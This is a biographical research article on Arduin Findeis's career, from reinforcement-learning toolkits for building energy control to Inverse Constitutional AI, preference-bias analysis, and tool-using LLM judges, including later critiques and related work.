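# Arduin Findeis: Career and Research on Human Feedback for AI

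## Doctoral training, early projects and the move to human feedback

Arduin Findeis is a machine-learning researcher who wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of Cambridge on how to evaluate advanced AI models. Most of Findeis's published work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and records of a person or another AI model choosing the better of two responses. Developers use these records both to train language models and to rank them. The records don't include reasons for the choices, so a preference for accurate answers can look much like a preference for long ones. Findeis's main research question is what leads people and AI models to choose one response over another.

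### Education and funding

Findeis took an undergraduate degree in mathematics at the University of Edinburgh and then an MPhil in Machine Learning and Machine Intelligence at Cambridge, according to a profile in AI4ER's *2020 Students*. AI4ER is a Cambridge doctoral training centre for the application of AI to environmental risks. Its students complete a one-year research master's degree before three years of PhD work, so Findeis, who joined in 2020, would normally have begun the doctorate in autumn 2021.

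Findeis did the doctorate in the Department of Computer Science and Technology, and its subject changed considerably along the way. AI4ER's undated *Students* list gives the project as "Applying reinforcement learning to grid-connected energy systems". The profile for the 2020 cohort gives the title "Automating the evaluation of machine learning applications and their environmental impact". This title is the later one, because Findeis refers to the energy work as previous. The supervisors at that point were Srinivasan Keshav and Jon Crowcroft, both of the same department. The University of Cambridge lists the thesis as *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, with Robert Mullins as supervisor and the dates 1 October 2021, 11 November 2025 and 3 March 2026.

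The environmental funding nevertheless paid for much of the later research. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) lists the AI4ER grant and a University of Cambridge School of Physical Sciences Award as support for Findeis, and acknowledges free research access to models from the AI company Anthropic. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) adds a PhD Tenth Term Funding Award from the Cambridge college Trinity Hall and a Research Studentship from the Cambridge Philosophical Society.

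### Controllers for buildings

The early projects applied reinforcement learning to energy use in buildings. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually learns to favour those that earn more. An agent controlling a house might read the indoor temperature and battery charge, decide whether to heat or store power, and receive a reward for keeping the bill low. Researchers train such agents in simulation because few occupants would want an untrained agent experimenting with their heating.

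Findeis (2022) discussed why better building controllers were rarely used in practice in *Towards a single controller that can make many buildings a little greener*, a Cambridge seminar talk on 14 October 2022. According to the talk's abstract, the operation of buildings accounts for roughly 28% of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. Most buildings run less well than they could. Controllers based on reinforcement learning or on model predictive control, which plans ahead with a mathematical model of the building, had cut emissions on test systems, but few were used outside the laboratory. Most needed an expert to tune them for each new building, which was prohibitively expensive, so a controller could do very well on a test system and still barely reduce emissions across a city.

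As a remedy, Findeis proposed a generalist controller that could run many different buildings without further tuning. The talk covered early experiments with two ways of training it: multi-task reinforcement learning, in which one agent learns many tasks together, and meta reinforcement learning, in which practice on many tasks should help the agent learn a new one quickly. Both methods need many simulated buildings.

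In 2022, Findeis published Beobench, a toolkit developed with Fiodar Kazhamiaka, Scott Jeen and Keshav to make simulated buildings easier to install. They were harder to install than the test environments used elsewhere in reinforcement learning because users had to set up a simulator such as EnergyPlus by hand or manage Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Beobench manages the containers in the background and provides one interface to three existing collections of simulated buildings, BOPTEST, Energym and Sinergym. Its developers believed this was the largest single collection of its kind.

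To run an experiment, the user writes a short configuration file that names the building and a script that contains the agent. Beobench then builds the container and runs the script inside it. The developers' example uses a five-zone building in a hot climate and an agent that takes 100 random actions, receiving a new observation and a reward after each. Moving the same agent to another building means changing a line or two of the configuration, which helps researchers test whether a controller works in more than one place. The paper appeared at the e-Energy conference, which the publication list *Arduin Findeis* dates to 28 June 2022. Beobench's developers no longer maintain it and advise people to use the underlying simulators directly.

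Bauwerk, the framework that Findeis demonstrated in the October talk, is a smaller project, a Python package of "super simple" environments that represent controllable buildings. Its code repository describes it as a benchmark for meta reinforcement learning and an attempt to bring greener controllers to more buildings. The 9 September 2022 release added a browser game based on a house with solar panels and a battery. By December 2022 Bauwerk had reached version 0.3.2, which still carried a warning that it was unstable and unsuitable for general use. Findeis seems to have published nothing further on the generalist controller. Of the four papers from 2022 to 2025 in that publication list, only Beobench is about buildings.

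### The turn to language models

Findeis's first listed paper on large language models (LLMs), *Do LLMs Selectively Encode the Goal of an Agent's Reach?*, appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. ML Anthology lists Laura Ruis as first author and Findeis as second, followed by Herbie Bradley, Hossein A. Rahmani, Kyoung Whan Choe, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel. Bradley was in the same AI4ER cohort as Findeis. Samuel Albanie, then in Cambridge's engineering department, supervised Bradley and later co-authored work with Findeis.

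In the AI4ER profile, Findeis gives a reason for working on evaluation. Testing machine-learning systems takes a lot of human labour. Experts assemble benchmarks, teams of testers look for failures, and crowd-workers label large logs of model output. Meanwhile, models improve faster than people's understanding of what the improvements imply, including for the environment. Findeis proposed to narrow this gap by automating parts of the work. Beobench also automated part of it, access to test tasks, so the change of subject was less abrupt than the titles suggest.

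By June 2024 Findeis had turned to feedback data. The first version of the paper on Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) came out that month. The method derives written principles from choices that annotators have already made. The finished paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025.

Author order is the best clue to who did what on the ICAI paper. Findeis is first author and Timo Kaufmann of LMU Munich is second, and both give contact addresses. Eyke Hüllermeier, of LMU Munich and the German research centre DFKI, is third, followed by Albanie and Mullins. Kaufmann and Hüllermeier had a background in the subject. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, including Hüllermeier, point out that user studies are costly and complex, so research on learning from human feedback often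 uses synthetic feedback. Mullins works mostly in a different area, and in *PhD Research Opportunities* invites projects in computer architecture, machine learning and hardware security, and mentions an interest in hardware for AI governance.

In September 2025, the same group without Albanie produced *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit for measuring the personality traits of AI models. They thanked Michael Amir and Eleanor Clifford for comments on earlier versions. In June 2026, Clifford and Amir were lead authors on *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, which critically re-examines ICAI. Findeis was third author and Mullins was last. The paper lists Clifford at Imperial College London and Cambridge, and Amir and Findeis at Cambridge, which is Findeis's most recent affiliation on record.

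Findeis's documented work with industry is a study, *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which Apple publishes on its machine-learning research site. Findeis and colleagues gave AI models web search and code execution to help them judge responses. Findeis is first author, followed by Floris Weers, Guoli Yin, Ke Ye, Ruoming Pang and Tom Gunter, and the paper appeared at the 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Kaufmann's Google DeepMind internship, which Findeis and colleagues disclose in *Feedback Forensics*, began after they had submitted that paper.

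### Pairwise preferences and their uses

The designer of a building controller can specify success as a formula, based on energy saved and the temperature maintained, but nobody has a comparable formula for a good answer to a question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the variant of reinforcement learning for such cases. Kaufmann and colleagues define it as learning from human feedback instead of an engineered reward.

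Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg and gets two responses. The first is just "seven minutes". The second lists times for soft, medium and hard yolks, with a tip about cold water and a wish for a pleasant breakfast. The user clicks on the second. A pairwise preference is a record of the question, both responses and which one the user chose. A collection of these records is called feedback data, and the person or system choosing is called the annotator. Comparing responses is often easier than scoring them. Findeis and colleagues note that an annotator can more easily pick the friendlier of two responses than score friendliness consistently across responses.

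Training on this data usually starts with a reward model, a second AI model that gives each response a score. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the choices. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers B is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)).

Equal scores give B a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Another method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. One click helps the egg list a little, but if thousands of users click on similar responses,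 the language model will write more responses like those.

The same records can rank models. When the two responses come from different models, each choice counts as a win for one of them, and a leaderboard adds up the results. Three sources of feedback data recur in Findeis's work, and Findeis and colleagues describe all of them in the ICAI paper:

- Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by the choices of a crowd of users, who write their own prompts.
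- AlpacaEval is a leaderboard for how well models follow instructions, with a human-annotated set of 648 pairs, each of which four annotators judged.
- PRISM contains 8,011 conversations on controversial and value-laden topics, in which 1,396 people from diverse backgrounds talked with 21 language models.

Human annotators are slow and cost money, so developers often use a language model to choose between responses instead. This AI judge ("LLM-as-a-judge" in the papers) reads the prompt and both responses and picks the better one. Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, gives the AI a constitution, a short list of principles written in advance by people, and uses its feedback to train a model. A principle can be as narrow as "select the more polite output" or as broad as an instruction to do what is best for humanity, from which models generalised in earlier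 work cited by Findeis and colleagues. They also cite work in which AI judges came close to human preferences without a constitution. ICAI reverses the process of Constitutional AI by starting with existing choices and looking for principles that might explain them.

That second direction is hard because the data doesn't record the annotator's reasons. The user with the egg would have produced the same click whether they liked the range of times, the layout, the length or the friendly ending, or simply knew that seven minutes was wrong for that yolk. Clifford and colleagues stress that the reasons behind a choice depend on context and that several considerations, some of them conflicting, can influence it at once, so there may be no single stable rule to recover.

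More data helps only if it includes cases where the possible reasons for a choice would lead to different choices. If the thorough answers in a dataset are nearly always the long ones, a reward model can fit the choices about equally well by rewarding thoroughness or length. The difference appears later, when a model that has learned to favour length pads out a simple answer. Annotators also make mistakes, and Findeis and colleagues cite studies in which people sometimes preferred assertive or grammatically correct text to true text. A model trained on such choices may acquire the same bias, and a leaderboard that counts them will rank biased models higher.

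## Experiments in reconstructing preferences from written principles

ICAI is Findeis's main attempt to identify the preferences behind a set of recorded choices. After deriving a constitution from those choices, the method gives it to an AI judge and checks how often the judge chooses the same way as the original annotators. If their choices mostly match, the constitution is at least a possible summary of the data, and a person can read it in a minute.

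### The problem and the algorithm

Findeis and colleagues treat the task as one of compression. They look for the constitution of at most n principles that lets an AI judge reproduce as many of the original choices as possible:

argmax_c { agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) subject to |c| ≤ n }

Here c is a constitution and |c| is the number of principles in it. The original choices are p_o, and p_M(c) are the choices a language model M makes when it follows c. The term "argmax" means the constitution that gives the highest agreement. Nobody can try every possible list of English sentences, so the algorithm looks for a good one in five steps:

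1. Generate. A language model sees one pair and the recorded choice, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain it. One prompt asks for likely rules. Another tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad responses, which draws out unflattering rules that a single prompt tends to miss.
2. Cluster. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and a standard clustering method groups near-duplicates.
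3. Subsample. The algorithm keeps one rule from each group at random.
4. Test. For every pair, a language model decides which response each principle favours, or that the principle doesn't apply. The algorithm compares these answers with the original choices.
5. Filter. It drops principles that are wrong more often than right and, by default, those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n, usually five.

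The order of the first two steps matters. Timothy Kostolansky (2024), in an MIT thesis also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, independently clustered the pairs first and then wrote principles for each cluster. The clusters followed conversation topics instead of preferences, and Kostolansky concluded that this approach failed to extract a constitution.

The ranking rule in step 5 favors principles that are accurate and apply to many pairs. For example, Findeis and colleagues tested "Provides a numbered list format" on the 648 AlpacaEval pairs. It applies to 12.2% of them, or about 79 pairs, and is right on 73.4% of those. It therefore gets 58 right and 21 wrong, a net of about 37. They also tested "Is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", which applies to 80.4%, or about 521 pairs, but is right on only 52.2% of those. It gets 272 right and 249 wrong, a net of about 23. The list principle ranks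 higher, even though it applies to far fewer pairs.

### Known rules and reversed choices

Most of the experiments used two OpenAI models, the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Findeis and colleagues usually averaged six runs and compared a model that used a constitution to choose the better response with the same model choosing without a constitution (the default judge).

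Findeis and colleagues began with artificial data, for which they knew the rules. Each of three datasets had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. One dataset followed arbitrary tastes: cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon ice cream over raspberry. Another favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the last reversed those choices. With a constitution, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 87% agreement on the arbitrary tastes, against 38% for the default judge. On the reversed choices it reached 84%, while the default judge got every pair wrong. The default judge was already perfect on the truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the constitution lowered its score to 92%. The researchers tested the principles on the same pairs that had produced them, so the figures show only that the method can recover simple rules.

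The printed constitutions for the arbitrary tastes mention cats and lemon, as expected, but they favour blue, contrary to the stated colour rule. The paper's appendix lists the paired options as cat and dog, blue and green, and lemon and raspberry, so the paper may state the colour rule backwards.

AlpacaEval was a harder test because the choices came from people. In each run, Findeis and colleagues derived a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. With the original labels, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 68% of the time with a constitution and 73% without one, so the constitution was useful only as a description of their preferences. The researchers then flipped every label, so that the response most annotators had rejected counted as the winner. With these labels, the constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement from 27% to 66%. On the full dataset, with 324 pairs for deriving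 the constitution and 324 for testing it, agreement was 61% with the constitution and 34% with the default judge.

The flipped-label result is weaker than it looks, because reversing the default judge's answers gives 72% agreement on the smaller test without any principles. Most of what the constitution conveyed may have been "pick the worse response". Findeis and colleagues similarly suspect that a few contrary principles may bring out an "opposite persona" in the model, which then picks worse responses even where no principle applies. Still, GPT-4o did follow written principles that went against its default judgments, which a judge must do if the method is to reveal unwelcome patterns. Using the same constitutions, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39% agreement. With the best constitution, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku reached 59% and 60%, while GPT-4o reached 70%.

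Findeis and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered. Without testing and filtering, agreement on the flipped AlpacaEval labels fell from 66% to 41%. The drop suggests that a language model's first guess at why someone made a choice is of little use until the algorithm has checked it against other choices.

### Individual users and regional groups

Findeis and colleagues next tested whether a constitution could describe one person's preferences. They picked two Chatbot Arena users with different preferences, one with 12 recorded choices and the other with nine, and derived three principles for each. For the first user's choices, agreement was 93% with that user's own constitution and 83% with the other user's. For the second user's choices, it was 94% and 80%. The default judge scored 83% for the first user and 89% for the second, so on average a personal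 constitution matched about one more choice out of 12 for the first user and half a choice more out of nine for the second.

The group experiment began with a pattern that PRISM's creators had found but could not explain. Annotators born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, while annotators born in another ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which the first group preferred Mistral-7b and 80 in which the second group rejected Llama-2-7b. The first group's constitution mostly favored concise answers and reached 77% agreement, compared with 58% for the default judge. The second group's constitution often favored more detail and reached 61%, compared with 57% for the default judge. Neither constitution worked well on the other group's choices.

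Like the two-user experiment, this one had no held-out pairs. The selection of pairs is also a problem, because Mistral-7b wrote the winning response in all 30 of the first group's pairs. Any good description of how Mistral-7b writes would therefore reconstruct the group's preferences. The group may well have liked the concise style, but the experiment can't separate that from other features of Mistral-7b's writing.

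### Biases in 13,000 choices

The largest experiment looked for biases that a developer might not want to pass on to a model. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena, and manually selected those that looked like problems. They tested these on 13,253 pairs, using GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model from July 2024, for every step. For each principle, the table gives the percentage of relevant pairs on which it matched the annotators' choice and, in brackets, the percentage of all pairs that were relevant. A figure below 50 means that annotators more often chose the response that the principle did not favour.

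| The principle favours responses that are... | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| overly lengthy | 57.7 (96.9) | 57.1 (97.1) | 52.2 (80.4) |
| in numbered lists | 71.6 (17.7) | 62.3 (45.5) | 73.4 (12.2) |
| definitive and lacking nuance | 49.1 (31.2) | 57.1 (11.4) | 58.6 (10.8) |
| too general and vague | 26.1 (23.1) | 26.8 (9.6) | 30.4 (15.7) |
| neutral at the expense of information | 58.0 (46.2) | 40.8 (10.2) | 50.0 (2.2) |

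The preference for longer responses is weak but affects nearly every pair, while the preference for lists is strong but affects fewer pairs. PRISM annotators tended to prefer longer responses even though the dataset's creators had told the models to keep their responses short. They also tended to favour neutrality on their controversial topics, while Chatbot Arena users tended to reject it, so training on both datasets would reward a model for opposite behaviour.

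GPT-4o-mini may not have applied every principle as worded. It applied the "overly lengthy" principle to 97% of Chatbot Arena pairs, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them contained an overly long response. The model was probably picking the longer response in each pair. If so, the finding is that people tend to choose longer responses, which may also contain more useful information, and not that they like padding.

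Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of social or cultural bias, such as bias about gender or minorities. They warn that such biases may still exist, since they may affect few pairs and have other plausible explanations. When a bias does appear, they suggest removing or rebalancing the pairs that support it. They later reused the testing step to measure personality traits.

### Limits of the principles as explanations

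A principle that matches annotators' choices may not be the reason for them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a dataset in which annotators explained their choices. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two chatbots politely ask what this means. The annotator chose the longer reply, which names both unfamiliar words, because the other reply seemed a little snarky in asking the user to rephrase the question in English. Without that explanation, a reader would probably guess that the annotator chose the longer reply for its detail or completeness.

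Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles only correlate with the choices, and that several quite different constitutions may fit the same data equally well. They add that summarising preferences in a handful of sentences loses detail, so a conventional reward model may be better when accuracy matters most. They argue that a troubling principle is worth investigating even if no annotator had it in mind, because a reward model trained on the data could pick up the same pattern. For example, some constitutions for the original AlpacaEval choices favour redundant or verbose responses. The risk of misreading a constitution is greater when it describes a demographic group, since someone could pick whichever explanation suited a prejudice. The ICAI software therefore displays a warning with every constitution it generates.

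### The 2026 re-examination

In June 2026 Clifford and colleagues, with Findeis as a co-author, raised the more basic objection that a list of principles is not a complete rule for making decisions. Suppose a constitution favours both detailed and concise responses. For the question about boiling an egg, the first principle favours the list of times and the second favours "seven minutes". An AI judge will still choose one, but the constitution doesn't specify how.

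Clifford and colleagues divide the process into three roles. The discoverer proposes principles, the annotator (here always an AI model) decides which response each principle favours, and the executor uses those decisions to make a final choice. In the original ICAI experiments, the executor was an AI judge that read the whole constitution. Clifford and colleagues compared this kind of judge with more transparent executors, which only combine the annotator's answers. A majority vote counts every applicable principle equally, while a priority vote follows the applicable principle with the best record. A decision tree learns a sequence of questions about the principles, and LightGBM combines many small trees.

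They ran the comparison on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. Each of the 18 combinations used 30 principles and a held-out test set of 128 or 400 pairs.

They also tried to improve the principles with a variant called ICAI+. It tests candidate principles early on a small sample, discards those that rarely apply or are often wrong, and has the discoverer rewrite borderline ones using examples of where they succeeded and failed. The original ICAI produced principles as narrow as a preference for "more specific hashtags". ICAI+ principles tend to be broader and to include exceptions. One example is a preference for concrete details unless the user has asked for brevity.

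| Executor | Agreement with original choices, ICAI (%) | Same, ICAI+ (%) | Agreement with AI judge, ICAI (%) | Same, ICAI+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| LightGBM | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

With the original principles, the AI judge and the majority vote made the same choice 73.4% of the time. ICAI+ raised this to 78.4%. The judge's agreement with the original choices rose from 64.5% to 65.5%, well within the margin of error, while the majority vote's agreement rose more and nearly matched the judge's. This near match is the paper's most practical result, because anyone can see which principles decided a majority vote. Some of the remaining disagreement between the two may come from ties, which the majority vote breaks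 by a fixed rule that the judge doesn't necessarily follow.

The decision tree did worst, and Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. A tree checks one principle at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the answer is whichever response, A or B, is favoured by most of d principles, where d is odd. A leaf can answer A only after the tree has found (d+1)/2 principles in favour of A, because otherwise the unchecked ones could still tip the majority to B. At most (d−1)/2 principles then remain unchecked, so each leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) of the 2^(d−1) combinations in which A wins. The tree therefore needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves. For 29 principles that is 16,384, too many for anyone to read. A small tree has to rely on a few principles, so it is a poor fit if the choices depend on many weak considerations.

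Models also disagreed about what individual principles mean. When two models both thought a principle applied to a pair, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time for the original principles and 73.0% for ICAI+. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its results section and full tables give it for ICAI+.) A model asked twice about the original principles gave the same answer 80.5% of the time. So part of the disagreement is noise, but models also seem to interpret the same principle differently, and ICAI+ did little to change that.

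Different discoverers also produced different principles from the same data. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 Chat's constitution included understanding the user's concerns and the context of relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting further discussion and giving practical advice about cash flow and maintenance. With an AI judge as executor, the two constitutions reached 65.7% and 66.0% agreement on the test pairs, respectively. This matches an earlier warning by Findeis and colleagues that several constitutions might fit the data equally well.

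These results mean that a constitution only partly explains why an AI judge reproduces an annotator's choices, because the judge can fill gaps and settle conflicts using preferences it already has. Those preferences can contribute a lot, since GPT-4o did slightly better without a constitution in the original AlpacaEval experiment. Clifford and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the discoverer, annotator and executor along with the principles. They also suggest that if a choice changes with the executor or annotator, a person should review that pair, or the principles, before anyone uses them to train a model.

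### Alternatives from other groups

Other researchers have tried to extract better principles from the same kind of data. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) asked for more general principles and grouped similar pairs before generating the principles. This raised agreement from 71.2% to 76.2% on pairs with a clear difference in quality, but only from 60.65% to 60.75% on an unfiltered dataset about harmlessness. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) had AI personas debate each choice, then drew principles from the arguments. They reported better average predictions on creative tasks.

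In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from the responses instead of guesses about the annotator. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two responses into a few features, and then measure which features predict the annotator's choices. Across seven datasets, these features captured on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over random guessing. Movva and colleagues report that the method outperforms ICAI.

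Bell and colleagues build a constitution from annotators' own written reasons and people's general statements about how AI should behave. Of 51 survey participants, 41 preferred it for personal use over one from ICAI. The general statements may explain much of this preference, since participants often praised the constitution's attention to safety, ethics and fairness, and a separate group that rated the principles one at a time showed no significant preference for either set.

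## Tests of AI judges with web search and code execution

ICAI measures whether a judge reproduces the annotators' choices, even when those choices are wrong. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the study from Findeis's internship at Apple, instead used pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Findeis and colleagues tested whether AI judges picked that response more often when they could search the web and run code.

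The tests used three kinds of response that are hard to compare: long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics. Someone reading two eight-sentence answers can miss one wrong date and judge by the quality of the writing. Someone who doesn't know a programming language may judge by how tidy the code looks. AI judges don't get tired, but they make arithmetic mistakes and can be confidently wrong about facts. In all these cases, the resulting feedback data may reward style over correctness.

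### How the system works

The system is an add-on to an ordinary AI judge. A language model first reads each response and answers short questions about it, such as whether it contains facts that a web search could check or whether running code might help. The answers determine which tools run. If no tool suits either response, the ordinary judge decides alone. If a tool suits only one response, the system chooses at random between using the tools and using the ordinary judge.

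The three tools check facts, code and mathematics. The fact-checker adapts an earlier method called the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It splits a response into single claims, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, and searches the web, by default up to three times per claim. A language model then decides whether the search results support the claim. Nothing else checks the quality of the web sources. The code tool uses OpenAI's code interpreter to write and run tests on each response. The mathematics tool uses the same interpreter with different instructions, because the code tool had not worked well on mathematics in early trials.

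Finally, a language model receives the prompt, both responses and the tool results, and picks the better response. It must consider the tool results but can pick against them.

Findeis and colleagues chose this fixed sequence because earlier prototypes, which gave the model more freedom, were much less reliable. They also tried giving GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the surrounding steps. Its agreement with the known answers stayed about the same or fell, and with one prompt it often replied in a format that the software couldn't read.

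### Pairs with known answers

Judges already scored close to 100% on parts of RewardBench, a standard collection of test pairs, so Findeis and colleagues built three harder sets:

- **Long factual answers.** GPT-4o-mini wrote two responses to each of 100 prompts. The researchers inserted one to three errors into one response by hand, tried to leave its style unchanged, and corrected any obvious errors in the other. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the worse response gives the tower nine storeys instead of eight and suggests sabotage as a possible cause of the lean.
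- **Hard coding problems.** For 310 competition problems, the correct response was the dataset's own solution and the incorrect one was a program by GPT-4 that failed. One problem asks for the smallest number that is at least as large as a given number and whose digits repeat at a given interval. For 1234 and an interval of two, the answer is 1313.
- **Hard grade-school mathematics.** The researchers kept 116 problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, and paired its answer with the reference answer. In one, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year. GPT-4o answered that the owner starts making money after 12 years, but that is only the break-even point, so the reference answer is 13.

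### Results on the target tasks

All the judges ran on OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The simple judge was a model with a short instruction to pick the better text. The ArenaHard judge was GPT-4o with a much longer prompt telling it to write its own response first and then compare the others with it. The table also includes RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 mathematics problems.

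| Task | Ordinary judge | Agreement without tools (%) | Agreement with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple, GPT-4o | 63 | 81 |
| Long factual answers | ArenaHard, GPT-4o | 78 | 80 |
| Hard coding problems | Simple, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31 | 71 |
| Hard coding problems | ArenaHard, GPT-4o | 38 | 72 |
| RewardMATH | Simple, GPT-4o | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| RewardMATH | ArenaHard, GPT-4o | 87.9 | 92.6 |

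On long factual answers, the tools helped the simple judge a lot and the ArenaHard judge very little. The two versions with tools scored almost the same because they differed only in the ordinary judge they fell back on, which decided about 2% of these pairs. The two-point gain over ArenaHard is two pairs in 100, too few to show that the tools improved on a good prompt.

Three human annotators also judged these pairs, calling 18% of them ties and agreeing with the known answers on 76.83% of the rest. If each tie counted as a coin flip, their agreement would be about 72%. The best tool-using judges did better than these annotators, who were not experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue may have affected the annotators' choices.

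Tools improved the judges' results most on coding. Without them, the judges picked the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. Findeis and colleagues suspect self-enhancement bias, a tendency of language models to prefer text like their own. GPT-4 had written every incorrect program, and all the judges were OpenAI models.

The dataset can't confirm this explanation, because its correct and incorrect programs came from different sources and the judges may have been reacting to some other difference in style. This also makes the gain harder to interpret, since reversing every choice of the unaided GPT-3.5-Turbo judge would have given 69% agreement, close to the 71% it reached with tools. Incorrect programs from several companies' models would have made a better test. Even so, running the code evidently stopped the judges from favouring the wrong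 programs, and a developer who had used the unaided judges to train a model would have rewarded code that didn't work.

On hard grade-school mathematics, judges with tools reached only around 56% agreement, and the ArenaHard judge without tools did better than every version with them. With 116 pairs, 56% is not clearly better than guessing. The set was unusually hard for GPT-4o, which had to reject its own mistakes. Findeis and colleagues checked the set against public reports of errors and found wrong reference answers to two problems, too few to change the result. They then solved the remaining problems themselves and found no more errors. The tools did much better on RewardMATH, so the poor result may reflect these 116 problems more than mathematics in general.

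### Losses on other tasks

A developer can't always sort pairs by subject before judging them, so the tools also need to avoid making judgments worse on other subjects. Findeis and colleagues tested the system on 1,554 RewardBench pairs about general chat and safety. The system used the ordinary judge for 73.9% of the decisions, and agreement fell by about two points at most.

The researchers then read 30 of the pairs on which the system had used tools and chosen wrongly. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. Some of these involved dangerous requests, where the better response was a refusal, but the system fact-checked both responses and chose the more accurate one. In 18 of the 30, including six of the nine with an unsuitable tool, the ordinary judge was also wrong.

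Agreement fell most on simple coding problems, by up to nine points. GPT-4-style judges already scored above 97% on these problems, which left little room for improvement, and errors in running the code may have introduced noise. The tools brought small gains on short factual questions. They helped the simpler judges considerably on simple mathematics but barely changed the ArenaHard judge's score. Findeis and colleagues concluded that external tools add cost and complexity and won't suit every use.

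### Sensitivity to prompts

The simple and ArenaHard judges both used GPT-4o and differed only in the prompt and in how the software read the reply. On long factual answers, the simple judge scored 63% and the ArenaHard judge scored 78%. A better prompt therefore added 15 points, nearly as many as the 18 that the simple judge gained from tools. Findeis and colleagues recommend testing simple changes like this before building more complex ones. The result also means that a new judging method can look impressive merely because its developers compared it with a poorly prompted judge.

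ArenaHard's prompt gives the judge more work, so some change in its score is unsurprising. Rewording a request without changing its meaning is a harder test of a judge's reliability. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) ran this test on 25 judges from six providers, using 880 items. One pair of prompts was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Models can also give different answers to an identical prompt, so the researchers ran each version twice and subtracted this variation.

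Rewording reduced agreement on all four of their tasks, and on two of them the effect met the researchers' threshold for practical importance. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary from one to five, about three times as large as on the next most affected task. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, so a judge that is always wrong in the same way gets a perfect score. Bellibatlu and colleagues had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because it always put the correct response first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. As with the coding pairs, a pattern in how the researchers built the test could make a judge seem better or worse than it was.

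Prompts seem to matter less for accuracy when the judge already has the right answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten recent reasoning models a question, the verified answer and a response to mark as correct or incorrect. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and it rarely changed much with the prompt. The scoring method partly explains these results, because the researchers treated the judges' own verdict as the correct mark whenever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, as they did on 553 of the 600 items.

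With detailed prompts, however, the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong response fell by 28.9 percentage points. Switching models could change that share by as much as 56.1 points. Two equally accurate judges may therefore reward quite different behaviour if a developer uses them for training.

### Later tool-using judges

Findeis and colleagues built a fixed procedure around a model that was poor at using tools on its own. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to use tools, in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their model, TIR-Judge, writes and runs code while it compares responses. During training, it gets full reward for a correct choice only if its code runs without errors, it calls the tool at most three times and its reply is in the right format. Otherwise, it gets a tenth of that reward for a correct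 choice. On chat and safety prompts, it gets full reward only if it doesn't call the tool at all, which discourages the kind of misplaced tool use that Findeis and colleagues had found.

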